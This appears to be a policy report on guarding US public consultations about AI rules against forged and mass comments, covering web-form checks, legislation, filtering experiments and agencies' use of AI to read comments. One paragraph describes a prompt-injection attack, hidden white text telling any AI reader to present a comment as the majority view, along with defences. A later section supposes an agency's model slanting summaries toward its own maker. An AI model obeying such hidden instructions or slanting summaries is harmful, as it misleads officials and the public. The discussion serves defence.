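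OpenAI's public request that political groups avoid astroturfing is weaker still, since it binds nobody. A donor could make its money conditional on disclosure and a vendor audit. Neither OpenAI's executives nor Anthropic is publicly known to have set such conditions.

### Persuasion and OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a risk that could delay a model's release. Its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. The company would release a model only if it rated each risk as medium or lower after adding safeguards. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o as medium for persuasion, by a narrow margin. The model's political texts were no more persuasive than human-written ones overall, but they did better in three of 12 comparisons.

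In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The revised framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems persuasion raises needed solutions across society. It said it would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

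The argument is reasonable on its own terms, since a distorted consultation would not cause mass casualties. The later finding that a chatbot's effect on opinion mostly fades within months also gives it some support. But the change moved the main safeguard from before a model's release to after it. Under the old framework, a model that out-argued champion debaters might have received a rating that blocked its release. Now OpenAI relies more on noticing misuse by its customers, including any campaigning for rules it would like.

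## How can a consultation on AI protect itself?

An agency can make a consultation much harder to fake without asking anyone for identification. It can confirm email addresses, contact a sample of the people named on comments, and refuse to treat the number of comments as a vote. Stronger checks keep out more honest people and still cannot reveal who paid for a campaign.

### At the web form

A CAPTCHA, the puzzle that Regulations.gov already uses, is the cheapest barrier. It stops simple scripts, but anyone with a small budget can get past it, because some firms sell solved puzzles by the thousand and current AI models can solve many of them. Some people fail the puzzles, especially those with poor eyesight. Newer versions score a visitor's behaviour instead, which is easier for most people but can penalise those who use privacy software. An agency that uses either kind should also accept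 comments by post.

With email confirmation, the site holds a comment until the sender clicks an emailed link. If a forger enters a victim's real address, the victim gets the email and can complain within days. The forger can avoid this by using addresses he controls, and anyone who owns a web domain can create thousands of them. But a thousand supposedly unrelated commenters with addresses at the same obscure domain are easy to notice. Confirmation costs very little, but some honest commenters will miss the email because it lands in a spam folder, and people without email need another way to take part.

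Identity checks are much stricter. A commenter might upload a driving licence, or sign in through a service such as Login.gov, which verifies people's identities for some federal programmes. This would block most comments from invented people and many filed under stolen names, but a company could still pay real people to comment, and a verified resident could still paste in a letter from a campaign or a chatbot.

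If each identity check cost $3, checking 10,000 people would cost $30,000, which many agencies could afford. Losing commenters is a bigger problem. About 40 percent of the individuals who answered the White House's request on its AI Action Plan were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. A strict check would have made them choose between giving their names and staying silent. Employees of AI companies might stay silent for fear of their employers, and some immigrants for fear of the government. The agency would also have to protect a file linking people's identity documents to their political opinions.

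A form can also ask whether anyone paid for the comment or supplied its text. Dishonest people will answer no, but a false answer gives investigators a specific statement to check. A consultant who files comments for many clients has more to lose from lying than a prankster does. Honest supporters of a campaign can answer the question in a few seconds.

Asking people whether they used AI is less helpful. Someone who used a chatbot to fix her grammar would say so, and officials might then take her less seriously, while a contractor who submitted comments in the names of 50 invented neighbours would deny it.

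### Sorting what arrives

Software that groups near-identical comments lets staff read a form letter once instead of 5,000 times. The main risk is that staff miss a paragraph a supporter has added about her own experience. They can avoid this by having the software display whatever each sender added to the template. The software will still fail to group some letters that a language model has reworded.

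Officials should label comments only as the evidence supports. They can defend the label "part of a mass campaign" by pointing to the matching text, but "AI-generated" would rest only on a detector's estimate. They should not label a comment "falsely attributed" until the named person has denied sending it.

Staff can only learn whether the named person sent a comment by asking that person. An agency would probably get more replies than Southern California's air district did if its form said it might contact people, and if staff wrote within days. They should use a postal address or telephone number that they found independently, since a forger may control the email address. A few hundred letters cost little, and checking won't exclude real commenters as long as staff don't discard a comment just because its sender didn't reply.

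### On the public record

Someone who finds her name on a comment she never sent will want it removed, but investigators may need the comment as evidence. The agency can remove the name from the public copy, add a note that the named person denies sending the comment, and keep the original on file. Staff should first check that the complaint comes from the person named. Otherwise an opponent could pose as real commenters and disown their comments.

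Publishing every comment, including copies, helps people discover that someone has used their names and lets outsiders find mistakes. While tracking a Census Bureau proposal, Marcum and Haddad saw that the gap between comments submitted and comments published stayed fairly constant. This first led them to suspect that the General Services Administration (GSA) had fixed the inflated counts on Regulations.gov. They then dated the change by comparing archived copies of the site's code.

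Officials sometimes exclude responses they believe are fake, as Britain's health department did with most responses to its vaping consultation. If they publish the results with and without the excluded responses, readers can see how much difference the exclusions make.

### The 2021 recommendations

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advised federal agencies on many of these steps in 2021, after three years of work that began with a forum on "mass and fake comments". ACUS attorney Danielle Schulkin summarised the advice in *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (The Regulatory Review, 2021). ACUS recommended tools such as reCAPTCHA and software that finds duplicate comments. It also advised agencies to be consistent and open about how they treat mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments, and to tell the public which kinds of comments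 would help them most.

All the participants agreed that stealing people's identities was wrong, but they disagreed about mass campaigns and comments written by bots. Some wanted agencies to discourage mass campaigns, arguing that rulemaking is not a referendum and that the extra comments only create work. Others replied that these campaigns can show what the public values or how willingly people will comply with a rule. Some saw a use for comments written by bots, which might catch broken links and wrong legal citations in a draft. ACUS did not settle these disputes, but advised agencies on how to manage the comments they received.

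Advocacy groups worried about the effect on real campaigns. In Free Press's *Pro Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, they welcomed the draft's attempt to separate real comments from fake ones but feared that it still treated mass comments as a disruption.

One recommendation would help with that problem. According to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*, ACUS suggested that agencies welcome a single comment with many signatures in place of thousands of identical ones. Officials then have one text to read, and the campaign can still show how many people support it. But the agency has to trust or check the signatures. Now that GSA has closed the comment-count loophole on Regulations.gov, a joint letter with 5,000 real signatures presumably adds one to the public count. That is reasonable if officials care about the argument,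 but it gives campaigners who want a large total a reason to go back to sending copies.

ACUS's recommendations aren't binding, and there appears to be no published tally of the agencies that have followed them. Regulations.gov has a CAPTCHA, and some agencies group duplicate comments. The Environmental Protection Agency does so, but that doesn't show that ACUS prompted it. GSA made the clearest recent improvement. It closed the loophole in September 2026, and six days later it relabelled the count and rewrote its description. Marcum and Haddad don't know whether their exposure of the loophole led to the changes.

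### A bill that keeps coming back

Clay Higgins, a Republican congressman from Louisiana, has twice tried to turn some of this advice into law. His first bill, H.R. 7528, had some support from both parties. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, voted for it in committee (House Oversight Committee, 2024), and the full House passed it in May 2024 (Office of Congressman Clay Higgins, 2024).

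A Senate committee then removed nearly everything the House had passed. U.S. Congress' *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024), as the committee reported it on December 17, would have required the White House budget office to report every year on the prevalence of mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments and their effect on rules. It put no new duties on individual agencies. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

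Higgins tried again with H.R. 9643, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026). The House committee approved an amended version by 24 votes to 19 in July. Only Republicans voted for it, and only Democrats against it, according to Legis1. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then.

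The committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), would require agencies to check "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to identify mass comments where practicable and label them. The budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance, and each agency would have a year to adopt a policy on posting and considering mass and computer-generated comments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, would have two years to study how common computer-generated comments are and how to identify them.

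| Provision | House bill, 2024 | Senate committee version, 2024 | House committee version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies check that a human submitted each comment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agencies label mass comments | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agencies may post one sample of a mass comment, with a count | Yes | No | No |
| Annual reports that cover falsely attributed comments | No | Yes | No |
| GAO study of computer-generated comments | Yes | Yes | Yes |

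The 2026 bill originally let agencies post a single sample of each mass comment, and the committee was right to remove that option. If an agency had posted one copy of a letter with a count of 8,000, people named on the other 7,999 copies could not have searched the docket to find out that their names had been used. Higgins said the committee had changed the bill to address the Democrats' concerns.

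The bill still has a large gap, because it has no provision on falsely attributed comments. Yet in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins justified the bill partly by describing false profiles that had sent identical comments. A person who types in a neighbour's name would pass the required check, because a human being is submitting the comment, but an advocacy group that collects real people's comments and uploads them with software might fail it, depending on the guidance.

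H.R. 9643 would also not cover most federal consultations on AI. It defines a comment as a submission under the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that covers proposed rules. On a plain reading, that leaves out requests for information, such as the one on the AI Action Plan, and the Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy. An agency could voluntarily apply the bill's safeguards to these consultations. The Senate committee's annual reports would have had the same limit, but they would have begun to measure false attribution, which nobody does now.

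### Do people object to AI filters?

A consultation could also lose public trust if people dislike having software screen their comments. *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E‐Rulemaking* (Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two online experiments with US citizens. Participants read a shortened version of a real proposal on who counts as a gun dealer, then real comments that were either all different or included repeated copies from both sides of the debate.

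In the first experiment, which had 149 participants, the copies did not discourage the people most engaged with gun policy. The researchers had expected them to, because earlier writers had argued that such spam puts people off. Engaged participants were more willing to use Regulations.gov than others whether or not they saw copies, averaging 3.71 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.19 for the least engaged. The copies had no significant overall effect on willingness to comment, trust in the agency or how legitimate people considered the rule.

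In the second experiment, 250 new participants also read a paragraph explaining how the agency dealt with offensive, duplicated or irrelevant comments. Of these, 82 read that staff did the filtering, 87 that AI did, and 81 that staff and AI did it together. The method had no significant overall effect on any outcome. Andreu Perez and colleagues concluded that people should accept AI filtering as readily as human filtering, provided agencies explain what the AI does.

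That conclusion is stronger than the results allow. Answers typically varied by about one point, so with just over 80 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a quarter of a point. It tested 18 combinations of engagement, copies and filtering method with about 14 people each, fewer than the guideline of at least 20 that the researchers cite. Only 51 participants were highly engaged, and highly engaged people are the most likely to comment.

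The scenario was also mild, because no participant had written a comment that a program then removed. Andreu Perez and colleagues caution that people might object more if AI summarised comments, which is how agencies are increasingly likely to use it. No published experiment appears to have told participants that the AI came from a company the rule would regulate.

### When agencies use AI to read comments

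Some governments have gone beyond filtering responses and begun using AI to read them. Canada used four language models to find themes in the responses on its AI strategy. In the United States, *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) reports that the White House budget office has explored using AI to sort comments by topic. It also reports that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led, worked on a tool to automate much of rulemaking, including the analysis of up to hundreds of thousands of comments. It adds that the Education Department appears to have used AI to review and answer comments, according to the National Student Legal Defense Network, which sued in October 2025 to find out how much. The lawsuit's allegation is not proof, and Skerry works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking.

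An agency could use AI to sort 50,000 differently worded comments in hours, though the model can miss an unusual argument or attribute a view to someone who never expressed it. Skerry adds that large numbers of AI-written comments could make the agency's model worse at analysing them, a problem she links to "model collapse". But model collapse happens when developers train models on other models' output, and a model used only to analyse comments isn't trained on them. Repetitive comments could still make its summaries less informative.

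Hidden instructions are a more immediate danger. A commenter could attach a document with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reader to describe the comment as the majority view. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agency can reduce the risk by extracting the plain text, having staff look at any comment that contains text addressed to the software, and having the model process each comment separately so that an instruction in one cannot change how it reads the others.

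Using AI in this way also creates legal risk. Skerry suggests, by analogy with cases on mathematical models, that an agency may have to tell a court how developers designed and adjusted the AI, what staff asked it to do, and how they checked its answers. Former federal officials have warned that judges may overturn actions that relied on AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports concerns that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend.

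An agency could struggle to give such an explanation if it kept no records. New National Archives guidance leaves agencies to decide case by case which AI materials to preserve (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). For a consultation, the safest choice is to keep the prompts, the model version and the complete output.

An agency faces less legal pressure in a request for information (RFI). A model's summary could leave out half of the responses without giving anyone grounds to sue. The omission might matter in court only later, if the agency relied on the summary to justify a rule.

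### A model with a stake in the answer

When an agency consults the public on AI, the company that makes the agency's own AI has an interest in the comments, which it wouldn't have in most other consultations. The Transportation Department has announced plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. If another agency used Gemini to summarise comments on testing the most capable AI models, Google would be supplying the official account of public opinion on how it should be regulated.

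There is no public evidence that a model has slanted such a summary in its maker's favour. But even if the model is fair, the conflict of interest would give losing commenters good reason to doubt the result. A small slant would also be hard to notice. A summary might describe industry's objections in detail and reduce 3,000 artists' complaints to "concerns about copyright", and each sentence would still be accurate.

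Choosing another supplier doesn't remove the problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI would both have to follow the rule, and each might gain from a rule that hurt the other. Running an open-weight model on the agency's own computers would keep the comments away from any company and prevent the developer from changing the model halfway through. But the model would still have any biases from its training, and many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which also have an interest in American AI rules.

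Since no supplier is neutral, the agency has to check how the models sort comments. It can have models from competing companies sort the same comments, then have staff read every comment on which the models disagree. It can also swap company names in a few hundred comments, as in the proposed test for slanted letters, to see whether a model plays down complaints more when they name its own maker.

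Both checks could miss a mistake that all the models share, so staff should also classify a random sample by hand. If they check 400 comments and find 20 errors, the error rate for the whole docket is probably between 3 and 8 percent. The direction of the errors matters more than the number. If errors were equally likely to go either way, 15 or more of the 20 would favour the AI industry only about 2 percent of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for such a result.

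Staff can also have the model assign each passage to a topic and quote the words that led to its choice, instead of asking it for a summary. They can then trace every claim back to a commenter. Skerry's proposed safeguards include disclosing when and how an agency used AI and having people verify the results. Publishing the prompts and classifications would let outsiders, including companies and campaigners who think the agency misread them, do some of that verification.

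### Arguments, surveys and citizens' panels

Officials can remove much of the incentive to fake comments by basing decisions on the reasons commenters give. Staff can list each distinct argument with its best evidence and leave out how many people made it. The agency can then publish its answer to each argument, even for a request for information. This takes staff time, and the list should include arguments about fairness and values as well as technical ones.

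A fake comment can still introduce false evidence. If officials intend to rely on a statistic or a first-hand account, they should ask for the source or speak to the witness. They would only have to do this for the few claims that could affect the decision.

The total number of comments still has some use. Marcum and Paine describe it as a rough "social barometer" and have built a public dashboard that shows how many comments federal dockets usually receive. An official can use the dashboard to see whether a total is unusual, which may be a reason to look for a campaign. The total cannot show what share of the public agrees with the comments.

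An agency that wants to know what the public thinks needs to survey a random sample. If it surveys 1,000 randomly chosen adults, the result will usually fall within about three percentage points of what it would get by asking everyone. A result based on 10,000 volunteers could be much further off. Random selection also keeps astroturfers from adding responses to the survey the way they can add comments to a consultation, because they can't choose to be surveyed.

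Surveys also have weaknesses. Many people refuse to take part, and small changes in the wording of a question about AI can shift the results by many percentage points. Most respondents have never thought about specific policy questions, such as when a developer should report a dangerous test result. A US agency also generally needs approval from the White House budget office before putting the same questions to ten or more people, and getting that approval can take months.

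A citizens' panel gives people time to think before they write recommendations. Organisers invite a large random group, then choose perhaps 50 of those who accept so that the panel resembles the population in age, region and education. Members hear from and question experts and advocates on several sides. Ireland used such a panel to consider its abortion law before the 2018 referendum.

A panel is expensive because organisers have to pay members and cover their travel and often childcare, and people who can't spare several weekends drop out. Lobbyists can also try to influence which experts and briefing papers are chosen. Organisers of a panel on AI should show the papers to both developers and their critics in advance, and they should not let a company with a stake in the outcome supply a chatbot to help members deliberate.

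### 10,000 responses on a frontier AI rule

Suppose a federal agency issues an RFI on whether developers of the most capable AI models should have to test them for dangerous abilities before release. It receives 10,000 responses. Software identifies 6,000 as copies or near copies from 12 campaigns, some for mandatory testing and some against, and the other 4,000 as distinct. These numbers are invented, but the total is close to the number of responses received for the AI Action Plan.

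The form had a CAPTCHA with an accessible alternative, and the agency also accepted letters. People who gave a name had to confirm an email address. The agency welcomed anonymous comments, and staff consider the arguments in them but do not rely on personal experiences they cannot check. The form asked whether anyone had paid for the comment or supplied its text.

Staff next write to 25 named people from each campaign and to 100 of the other named senders. At $2 each, the 400 letters cost $800. If a third of the recipients reply, the agency will hear from about eight people per campaign. If half the names in a campaign are false, and real and false names are equally likely to produce a reply, the chance that all eight replies come from real supporters is 1 in 256. The test would usually miss a campaign in which 5 percent of the names were false, but that much forgery is unlikely to change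 a decision based on the reasons people give. If anyone denies sending a comment, staff contact more people from the same campaign and ask the organiser for its sign-up records.

Agency staff can read the responses themselves instead of relying on an AI model. At five minutes each, 4,000 distinct comments and 12 form letters take about 334 hours, so four people can finish in a little over two weeks. Checking what supporters added to the form letters makes the job somewhat longer. Staff then use two models from competing developers to search for arguments they missed, and look up every passage the models suggest. Because the models can only add to the staff's list, a model biased towards its developer cannot remove a criticism.

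Finally, the agency publishes every comment, labels those from campaigns, lets people report misuse of their names, and answers the main arguments. It also commissions a survey of 1,000 adults, having applied for approval before the consultation opened. It rejects several other measures.

| Rejected measure | Reason |
|---|---|
| Identity documents | Would deter whistleblowers and other anonymous commenters without revealing sponsors |
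| Discarding comments that a detector flags | At a 1 percent false positive rate, could remove about 40 of 4,000 human-written comments |
| A compulsory question about AI use | Would mostly expose honest people to suspicion |
| Posting one sample per campaign | Would hide stolen names from the people they belong to |
| A citizens' panel | Too early, because the agency has no specific options to put to it |

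A panel might be worth the money later if the agency had to make a value judgment, such as how much risk to accept in return for letting anyone download a powerful model.

The plan would have to change for a much larger docket. One person working full time would need about 83,000 hours, or some 40 years, to read a million distinct comments. The agency would therefore need AI to do much of the first reading, which would make the checks for a model's bias towards its maker essential.
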